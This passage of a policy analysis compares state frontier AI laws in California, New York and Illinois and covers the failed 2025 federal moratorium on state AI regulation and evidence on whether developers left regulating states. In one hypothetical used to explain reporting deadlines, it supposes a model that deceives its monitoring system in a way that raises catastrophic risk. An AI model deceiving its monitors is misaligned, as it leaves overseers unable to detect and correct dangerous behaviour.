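New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws. Amendments before passage had cut the bill's four main requirements to two, a safety plan and incident reporting, according to *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The legislature had thus already dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, the two parts that MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes are missing from the final law.

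The June version of New York's RAISE Act was still closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). The bill also covered some smaller models, including some made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million.

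New York has fewer AI developers to lose than California, so the more serious threat there was that companies would withhold models from its residents. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, defended it by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seat belt or airbags (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). The comparison suggests an answer to the threat, since carmakers did not abandon large markets when they had to install airbags. MultiState expected AI developers to comply too, and thought that covering any model "operating" in New York would create a national standard in practice.

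The comparison works well for a duty to write a safety plan, which costs about the same however many states the developer sells in, but less well for the ban on risky releases. A carmaker can check whether a car has airbags, but a developer could not be sure whether a court would later find a model's risk "unreasonable". According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A cautious developer might therefore have had a legal reason to release a model everywhere except New York.

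Governor Kathy Hochul removed that reason when she negotiated the final text. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that she signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

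The amendments replaced the entire June text. They left out the ban on risky releases and the clause on distilled models, and cut both maximum penalties by 90%. Much of the new wording came from California's SB 53. The opening findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) include California's first finding, that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation", with the name changed to New York. They also keep California's mention of wildfire forecasting as a benefit of AI.

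The most obvious reason to copy California was that developers would already be complying with its law. Copying also had a political advantage. After Newsom signed SB 53, MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states would be harder for the federal government to override. Opponents of state laws complained mostly about conflicting rules, and nearly identical rules in two states weaken that complaint. Federal override was a real threat at the time, since President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in the same month that Hochul signed the bill. This doesn't prove what persuaded Hochul, who may simply have preferred the milder law.

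New York kept some rules of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's running costs. The amended act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, language that SB 53 lacks. New York's legislature thus wrote into the law the kind of reach that Wiener had claimed for SB 1047.

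### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes him calling Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". Like Wiener, he presented regulation and growth as compatible.

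The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is the yearly outside audit that both states had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the act's penalties and dates, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives its reporting deadline.

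| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | New York RAISE Act, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Anyone who has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same as California | Closely follows California and New York |
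| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Adopt a safety protocol and review it yearly | As in California, but "in detail" | Publish, implement and update yearly |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
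| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for disclosure statements and fees | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026, the state's default for new statutes | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

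### Where the laws conflict

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks Illinois has reinforced a common model for state regulation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, another law firm, think it has added to an "emerging patchwork" (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three enacted laws differ, but a developer can obey all of them. In each row of the table, a company that meets the strictest rule also meets the others.

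One compliance program could therefore cover all three states. A large developer would write its framework in the detail that New York requires and publish it once. It would pay for the Illinois audit and set up the anonymous reporting channel that California requires for safety staff. For each new model, it could use the same transparency report in California and New York, since the two statutes list the same contents.

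A developer can, for example, meet the incident-reporting deadlines in New York, Illinois and California by sending all three states a report on New York's schedule. Suppose a developer learns at noon on a Monday that a model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the report is due by noon on Thursday. If the developer sends it to Illinois and California at the same time, it meets the Illinois deadline and is 12 days early in California. Reporting early carries little risk of locking in a mistake, because California and New York let developers amend their reports.

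The remaining differences take time and money to handle. In New York, a large, privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it and renew its disclosure statement at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. All three states also require regular summaries of the risks from models a developer uses internally, so the developer has to send summaries to three agencies.

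Penalties can also add up across states. A developer that failed to report an incident to any of them could owe up to $3 million in total for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. Those amounts equal 0.6% and 1.4% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. A company would want to avoid these penalties, but it seems unlikely to move its headquarters over them, especially if the duties would still apply after the move.

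The June version of the RAISE Act came much closer to conflicting with California's law. A developer could have published every document that SB 53 requires and released its model lawfully in California, but the same release could have been illegal under New York law. The only sure way to comply with both laws would have been to keep the model out of New York.

Conflicts could still develop. Three attorneys general might disagree about whether the same framework is adequate. California may change its definitions after the Department of Technology's yearly reviews, and New York's office may add reporting requirements. To limit such differences at the federal level, SB 53 allows the state to let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The New York State Senate copied this clause but still requires developers to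 send the state a copy of each federal report.

California and Illinois legislators accept the argument for uniform rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state. Legislators in both states disagree with supporters of a single federal rule partly over who should write the common rule and how strict it should be.

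### Whether copying leaves only the weakest law

Someone who wants strict regulation could object that when states copy each other's laws, the mildest version tends to spread. Once California has a law, a governor elsewhere can ask why her own state needs a tougher one, and companies can say that any added requirement contributes to a patchwork of state laws. This fits what happened in New York, where the legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases and the governor replaced it with California's disclosure rules.

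Lofgren made a similar complaint in 2024, objecting that the standards SB 1047 referred to did not exist yet. Wiener replied that legislators will never pass any law if they insist on waiting until standards are completely clear. By the same reasoning, a modest law is worth having now because legislators can strengthen it later. The legislature anticipated this in SB 53's findings, which acknowledge that smaller developers may one day need "additional legislation".

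Illinois is the best evidence that states can build on a modest law. Its legislators adopted the common definitions, matched New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties, and added the audit. According to the law firm Akerman, the audit matters because California and New York require developers to follow their own frameworks but have no clear way to check that they do. In an earlier analysis of SB 53, the same Assembly committee said that California's audits would not start until 2030, so that the small AI auditing industry could grow. Illinois will start two years sooner. Fiefia said that Utah's lawmakers were also considering mandatory audits and discussing how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

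But the Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily, and one that finds its framework too demanding can rewrite it. In California and New York, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which might embarrass the company but would not stop it. As Akerman notes, the Illinois act does not on its face let the state decide which models are good or bad. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also omit SB 1047's prohibition on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Since 2025, states have improved how developers are checked without limiting what they may release.

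If developers stay in California under SB 53, that is good evidence that disclosure rules and penalties of $1 million do not drive them out. It is much weaker evidence about how they would have responded to the stricter SB 1047, which could have stopped them from releasing a model.

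## The case for one federal standard and the 2025 moratorium

Most supporters of preemption argue about who should regulate frontier AI, so evidence that developers stayed in California would not rebut their argument. Someone could be certain that no developer will ever leave and still think that California should not write the rules.

### A national market

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that "AI doesn't understand state borders" (Fortune, 2025). A frontier developer trains one model and sells it in all fifty states, so a state rule that changes the model changes it for everyone. Fu and Phillips-Robins relate this to the economic principle that the most local government able to manage an issue should govern it, provided its own people bear the full effects of its policy. California can't meet that condition for frontier models, because most of their American users live elsewhere.

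The case for one federal standard is strongest where state rules on model development conflict, and so far they mostly don't. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025 that conflicting state laws on model development were a plausible threat but had not yet materialized. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws, but one compliance program can satisfy all three.

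A national market is also a reason to adopt a national rule, and removing state rules does not by itself create one. When Congress has overridden state laws on a new technology, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule.

### Rules from a legislature that most people can't vote for

If companies find it cheapest to comply with California's law by following it nationwide, people in Ohio live under a rule made by legislators they can't vote out. Several Republicans objected in 2025 that a few large Democratic states would decide the nation's AI policy in this way. In a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, also complained of lost democratic accountability.

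Congress has acted on such a complaint before. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that barred state labeling rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions from this and similar cases: a state has adopted an unusual rule, the rule is a bad one, and it has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Vermont's law met all three. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending.

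SB 53 probably meets the third condition, since New York and Illinois copied much of it. It is less likely to meet the second, because it mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. SB 1047 and New York's original ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable" risk would have been better targets.

Defenders of state laws can reply that Ohioans are represented in Congress, which can override California's laws. But Senator Wiener has complained that Congress almost never passes technology legislation. This weakens the reply, because a Congress too gridlocked to regulate AI may also be unable to correct a state that regulates it badly.

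### National security

Frontier AI laws mainly address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which no state can contain within its borders. The federal government also has most of the relevant expertise. Fu and Phillips-Robins compare frontier AI to nuclear power, where a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966 led Congress to create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They also cite the Food and Drug Administration, which employs thousands of scientists and which fifty states could not each replicate.

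The need for expertise depends on what a law requires officials to do. California can receive a developer's safety framework and incident reports without employing weapons scientists, but it would need considerable expertise to prove that a particular model posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone build a weapon. The national security argument is therefore weak against SB 53 and much stronger against SB 1047. In both historical cases, Congress also had to create the federal agency before anyone could rely on its expertise.

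### Small firms and compliance costs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulations (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that small businesses suffer most, as opponents of SB 1047 had also argued. Richards noted that states and localities had introduced over a thousand AI bills in less than half a year.

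Supporters of this argument often cite two figures. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. Crenshaw, also of the Chamber, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output.

Both figures measure the cost of having rules. The patchwork argument depends on how much more a firm pays to follow several differing rules than to follow one. A federal law with Colorado's duties would cost a Colorado firm about as much as the state law does, and would extend that cost to firms in the other 49 states.

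Colorado's law covers decisions about matters such as housing and jobs, so it can reach an ordinary business that screens applicants with software. Frontier laws place almost all their duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small firm can reasonably complain about differing rules on the use of AI, but it can hardly make that complaint about SB 53.

### China

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China overtake them. State laws could have this effect only if they delayed frontier developers by enough to matter. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the state's approval. A ban on unreasonable risks could cause real delay, since a cautious developer might keep testing for months, but it would cause the same delay if Congress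 enacted it. The strictness of the rules therefore affects speed more than which government writes them, and a single strict federal standard could slow developers more than three mild state laws.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the benefits of preemption comes from CCIA, a technology trade group. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, claims that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 through 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper procurement and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

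Wagener calculates the smaller figure from government spending on professional services such as consulting and accounting, which is about $1.3 trillion per decade. Workers who use AI tools are 15% more productive, so if uniform rules raised AI use at these firms by 20%, productivity would rise by 3% (15% × 20%), and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

Wagener assumes the 20% and offers no evidence for it. The multiplication is also correct only if another 20% of all workers start using AI. If instead 40% of workers already use it and that share grows by a fifth, to 48%, productivity rises by 8% × 15%, or 1.2%, and the saving is about $16 billion. The government would get even that only if contractors passed on all of their savings in lower prices.

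The tax figure has a much bigger problem. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year alone. He adds up the gains for each year from 2026, which come to about $3.2 trillion, and takes 17.3% of the total, the usual federal share of the economy. The result is $561 billion.

But Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, and Wagener's table presents all of it as the effect of preemption. His calculation is right only if, without preemption, AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years. Wagener himself writes that state laws would push "most" of the domestic benefits, not all of them, beyond the ten-year period.

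A less extreme assumption is that state laws would delay every gain by one year. The government would then collect each year's gain a year late, and by the end of 2035 it would have missed only the last year's $114 billion, based on his table. A two-year delay would cost $213 billion. Neither figure is a forecast, since nobody has shown that state laws would delay AI across the whole economy by even a year.

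Wagener had published a lower estimate six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in AI use due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Procurement savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
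| Extra federal revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though Wagener had become less optimistic about how much AI helps each worker. In May he assumed a constant $120 billion of extra output each year, but in November he assumed the gain would grow from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035. Both times, he took someone else's forecast of the gains from AI and attributed all of them to preemption.

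The estimate also covers every state law aimed at AI. Wagener counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. PolitiFact found that most enacted laws dealt with subjects such as health care, government use, crime, employment and elections, so even a correct estimate would show very little about the cost of frontier laws. The figure has become a standard part of the industry's case, although Broadband Breakfast notes that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

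### The House ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ban on state AI laws into the budget bill in May 2025. The committee's first text would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). Before the full House voted, Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to remove the ban in the Rules Committee. Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reports that the House passed the whole bill 215 to 214.

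The ban was subsection (c) of section 43201 in the text from U.S. Congress. The rest of the section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. States could keep enforcing a law that met all of these conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and procurement so that people could adopt AI more easily;
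- it imposed no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way;
- any fee or bond it imposed was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

States could also enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

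The drafters joined the three conditions with "and", so on a literal reading, a general consumer law would have qualified only if its primary purpose was to help AI. A court might have avoided this result by finding that such a law did not regulate AI.

Frontier laws had no such exemption. SB 53 singles out AI developers, requires documents from them and punishes violations with civil penalties, so California could have passed it but could not have enforced it until 2035. A criminal provision, like the perjury clause that Wiener dropped from SB 1047 to satisfy its critics, would have survived, so a state determined to regulate developers would have had a reason to threaten them with prosecution.

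The ban also reached far beyond frontier models. Its definition of an automated decision system covered any process based on "data analytics" that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed state laws that the ban would have made unenforceable. Her examples included Colorado's ban on rent-setting algorithms, civil penalties for election deepfakes, and the right to opt out of profiling under 17 states' privacy laws.

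Congress's power to enact the moratorium was doubtful. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private parties in that field, and the House bill put no duties on AI companies. Hung's (2026) law journal article on the ban examines the related doctrine against commandeering, which bars Congress from giving orders to state governments.

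### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Republicans used a process called reconciliation, which allows a budget bill to pass the Senate by a simple majority. Other bills usually need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held well under 60 seats. But reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that don't affect the budget or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A plain ban on state laws was unlikely to pass this test.

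Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His 5 June text offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program if they paused their AI rules (Roll Call, 2025). By 23 June he had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025). On 27 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, decided that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States.

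Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about which money was at stake. The government had already promised states $42.45 billion through BEAD, but they had not yet spent it. Cruz's side called the $500 million program "optional" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. Cantwell replied in a committee paper that the government could take back the older money and attach the AI condition when it redistributed the funds.

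*The AI moratorium*, by the legal research institute LawAI, found some truth in both positions. Under the revised text, a state that declined the new money could regulate AI and would keep its existing grant, but a state that accepted any of it and then enforced an AI law could lose its entire grant.

If the 50 states divided both funds equally, each would receive $10 million in new funding and put $849 million in existing funding at risk. Only a state with no plans to regulate AI would find that attractive. LawAI noted that wealthy states such as California and New York could decline, while poorer and more rural ones might accept. The budget rules had forced Cruz to replace a ban with a funding offer that the states closest to passing frontier laws could most easily refuse.

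### The five-year compromise

Republican senators still objected. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) lists four among the plan's fiercest critics: Rand Paul, Ron Johnson, Josh Hawley and Tennessee's Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn wanted to protect children's safety laws and the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against unauthorized AI copies of a performer's voice.

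On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to list both kinds of law as exempt. But the exemption applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, published that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws it named. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden, which a court could easily call disproportionate. They also expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to stop it, leaving judges to decide, one law at a time, what counted as an undue or disproportionate burden.

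The R Street Institute took a more favorable view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that general laws on unfair practices, civil rights and product recalls would stay in force and that the new wording only added specific examples. This may be right about civil rights law, which applies to human landlords as well as algorithms. But the argument doesn't cover the ELVIS Act, whose AI provisions are the reason Blackburn wanted an exemption.

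Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night. In a statement published by Axios (2025), she wrote that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework". She then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision.

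The Senate adopted their amendment by 99 to 1 shortly after four in the morning on 1 July. Its operative text, as published by the Senate, is "Strike section 40012," which was the broadband provision. Hung says the Senate struck section 43201(c), but that was the House's outright ban, which the senators did not vote on.

### Who opposed the moratorium

Officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Deseret News (2025) reports that 17 Republican governors, including Utah's Spencer Cox, wrote to the Senate majority leader against it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led the effort and presented it as a defense of states' right to regulate. Democratic governors and state officials also criticized the moratorium, as did attorneys general, who would have lost the power to enforce many existing laws.

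Parents whose children had died after online harms wanted to still be able to hold companies responsible. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, objected that states would lose their protections and get nothing from the federal government in return.

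Other groups defended particular laws. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety worried about the moratorium's effect on state rules for self-driving vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The country music industry wanted to protect the ELVIS Act. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators liked their own states' AI laws or feared losing broadband grants. Few of these opponents were mainly concerned with frontier models.

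Developers were also divided. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and Altman had welcomed the idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year version in a June 2025 New York Times essay. He thought it was too blunt for such a fast-changing technology and asked Congress for a federal transparency standard instead.

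### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Hung calls the vote "a clear rejection" of a decade-long federal moratorium. The vote clearly defeated this proposal, but its margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed a moratorium. Cruz, who had written the provision, voted to remove it, as did the many Republicans who had been ready to pass it a day earlier. The only senator to vote against removal, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the budget bill as a whole, so even his vote doesn't clearly show support for the moratorium.

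Axios calculated on the eve of the vote that the amendment needed four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. The Texas Tribune had already named four Republican opponents of the moratorium, and a fifth, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, joined as a cosponsor of the amendment, according to the Congressional Record. If every senator had voted on his or her own view of the moratorium, the result might have been close to 52 to 48. Once Blackburn changed sides, the remaining supporters were probably going to lose, so they had little reason to go on record against child-safety laws. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" with her support. He had an interest in thinking so, but Steyer, who opposed the moratorium, also said that it had looked as if it might survive hours earlier.

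The two sponsors of the amendment to remove the moratorium didn't oppose preemption in general. Blackburn wanted federal protections first, through laws she described as preemptive. Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, welcomed the chance to work on "a new federal framework". A senator could vote to remove a moratorium that came without federal rules and later, without contradiction, vote for a federal law that replaced state rules.

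The vote is better evidence about that kind of preemption. The moratorium's supporters had the backing of the White House's technology advisers and some of the largest technology companies, and needed only a simple majority, but could not keep their own party united. LawAI concluded that any new moratorium would probably need to be paired with some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

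### The defense bill

Supporters tried again within five months, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. S&P Global (2025) reported on 2 December that President Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium, either in that bill or by executive order. CCIA had published its $600 billion estimate four days earlier, with the defense bill in mind.

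The Byrd rule doesn't apply to the defense bill, so supporters no longer had to present their ban as a spending condition. But the bill could be filibustered, so they needed Democratic votes. They also faced some of the same Republican objections as in the summer. According to Reason (2025), Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy considered the proposal federal overreach. The White House had already held back a draft executive order after Republican lawmakers complained that it violated the spirit of federalism. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, and Congress left the proposal out. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December.

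## Whether AI developers have left regulating states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have since leased much more office space in the state, and investors have put record sums into California AI companies. Some companies and wealthy people have left California or talked of leaving, but the reasons they gave, or that reporters found, had little to do with frontier AI laws.

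### Where OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded

A lease is better evidence of a developer's plans than a letter to a legislator, because the developer has to pay for the lease. It also roughly indicates where the developer expects to employ people.

OpenAI's San Francisco office space passed 1 million square feet in March 2026, when the company subleased part of Dropbox's former headquarters, according to The Real Deal (2026), a property news outlet. OpenAI has also leased an entire five-building campus in Mountain View, according to the campus's owners, KREF and TMG Partners. SFist's *OpenAI to Expand to East Bay* (2026) describes another lease, in Richmond, probably for robotics. Maxwell (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* that OpenAI took another San Francisco office in November for the hardware business it is building with the designer Jony Ive.

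Anthropic has also passed 1 million square feet of office space, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). Commercial Observer's *San Francisco Office Demand Set to Climb 15% in 2026* (2026) covers a large San Francisco lease that Anthropic signed in the month SB 53 took effect. MySweetImmo's *Immobilier à Manhattan* (2026), a French article based on figures from the property broker Newmark, reports Anthropic's big Manhattan lease.

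| Lease signed or reported in 2026 | Developer | Location | Square feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | San Francisco | 420,000 |
| March | OpenAI | San Francisco | 280,000 |
| By March | OpenAI | Mountain View | 450,000 |
| March | OpenAI | Richmond, California | 202,000 |
| July to September | Anthropic | Manhattan | About 466,000 |
| November | OpenAI | San Francisco | 115,000 |

The five California leases total almost 1.5 million square feet. Anthropic signed the Manhattan lease after New York's governor had signed the final RAISE Act, so the company was expanding into a second state with a frontier AI law.

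Anthropic also leased an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the third quarter, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Cambridge Plays Catch-up in AI Office Space Race*. Massachusetts is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law. But opening an office there did not mean leaving California, where Anthropic was adding space in San Francisco the same year.

### Office demand from the wider AI industry

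Most AI companies are too small to have any serious duties under SB 53. Their leases are still relevant to Andreessen Horowitz's broader claim that California's reputation for burdensome rules discourages technology companies from locating there.

AI companies accounted for 15% of San Francisco's office deals in 2024, according to data from the property broker JLL cited in The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases 350K sf building in San Francisco's Mission Bay* (2024). Maxwell reports that by November 2026 they accounted for more than half of the year's leasing. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the increase is too large to be explained by that alone. Over nearly the same period, the city's office vacancy rate fell from a record 37.3% to 29.7%.

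The empty offices may also help explain the boom. A company that needed a whole building quickly could find one in San Francisco, whatever it thought of the state's AI laws. The city's growth alone therefore can't show whether regulation discouraged any companies, and comparing it with other places is more useful.

In Commercial Observer's *AI Is Rewiring the Office-Leasing Playbook* (2026), Ryan Masiello, a co-founder of the property software company VTS, reports where AI companies are seeking office space. San Francisco and San Jose account for 55% of the demand in the markets VTS tracks, and two Manhattan districts account for another 19%, so nearly three-quarters is in California and New York, which both have frontier AI laws. Demand grew by 85% in a year across the country and by 179% in the largest AI hubs, so it must have grown by less than 85% in the remaining markets combined. If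 state AI laws were pushing the industry elsewhere, demand should have grown faster in those markets than in the hubs.

Some individual cities are growing faster. Masiello reports a 390% increase in Seattle. This is consistent with some movement away from California, but he attributes it to costs and talent, saying companies find experienced engineers there at a lower cost than in the Bay Area. He also expects AI companies to open offices near their customers in other industries. In Austin, AI companies are looking for 1.2 million square feet, compared with the 3.1 million that the property broker CBRE counted in San Francisco at about the same time.

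New York's figures are less certain. Newmark counted about 3 million square feet of AI leases in Manhattan in the first nine months of 2026, against just under 1 million in all of 2025. Commercial Observer's *San Francisco's AI Leasing Leads National Office Demand in Q1* (2026) reports JLL figures showing that AI companies leased 415,000 square feet in New York in the first quarter of 2026, double the total for 2025. That implies a 2025 total of about 208,000, roughly a fifth of Newmark's. The brokers probably define an AI company differently, but both found rapid growth in the months after Governor Hochul first signed the RAISE Act.

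### Investment in California companies

Companies based in California raised about $366 billion in venture capital between January and August 2026, according to the data firm PitchBook. The Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026) puts this at both around 90% of the US total and three times what all the other states raised together. These figures conflict, because a 90% share would be nine times the rest. PitchBook's figures for the first half of the year, more than $335 billion out of a national total above $400 billion, suggest a true share of about 80%.

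OpenAI and Anthropic, California's two best-funded AI developers, raised half of the $366 billion in venture capital that went to companies in the state. The other California companies raised about $183 billion. National Law Review's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* puts the state's full total at more than three times that of the other 49 states combined, which would mean that those states raised less than $122 billion. Even without OpenAI and Anthropic, California would therefore have raised about 50% more than the other 49 states.

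These figures record investment by where a company is based, which may not be where it spends the money. If a San Francisco developer raises $10 billion and uses most of it to build a data center in another state, the whole sum still counts as investment in California. The figures are therefore good evidence of where developers have their headquarters, but not of where they train their models.

The venture investors' association NVCA warned in 2024 that even a slight migration of AI startups could reduce California's tax revenue. The state has since collected a surge of income tax on stock market gains, which the Los Angeles Times credits to AI. Its forecast for the fiscal year has gone from a $12.6 billion deficit to a $4.5 billion surplus. Some startups may still have left, but any revenue lost as a result was small compared with the revenue gained from the boom.

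### The office expansion that OpenAI reportedly paused

The best-known report of a developer changing its plans because of SB 1047 appeared on 22 August 2024, the day after OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener. NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), which carries a Bloomberg story, cites one anonymous person familiar with OpenAI's property plans, who said the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California.

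If OpenAI did pause, the pause was short. On 23 September 2024, The Real Deal reported that the company had subleased a 315,000-square-foot building in San Francisco, in the city's largest office deal of the year. CoStar News (2024) also reported that OpenAI had finalized the agreement. Governor Newsom had not yet acted on SB 1047, which he vetoed on 29 September (Bloomberg Government, *Gavin Newsom Blocks Contentious AI Safety Bill in California*, 2024).

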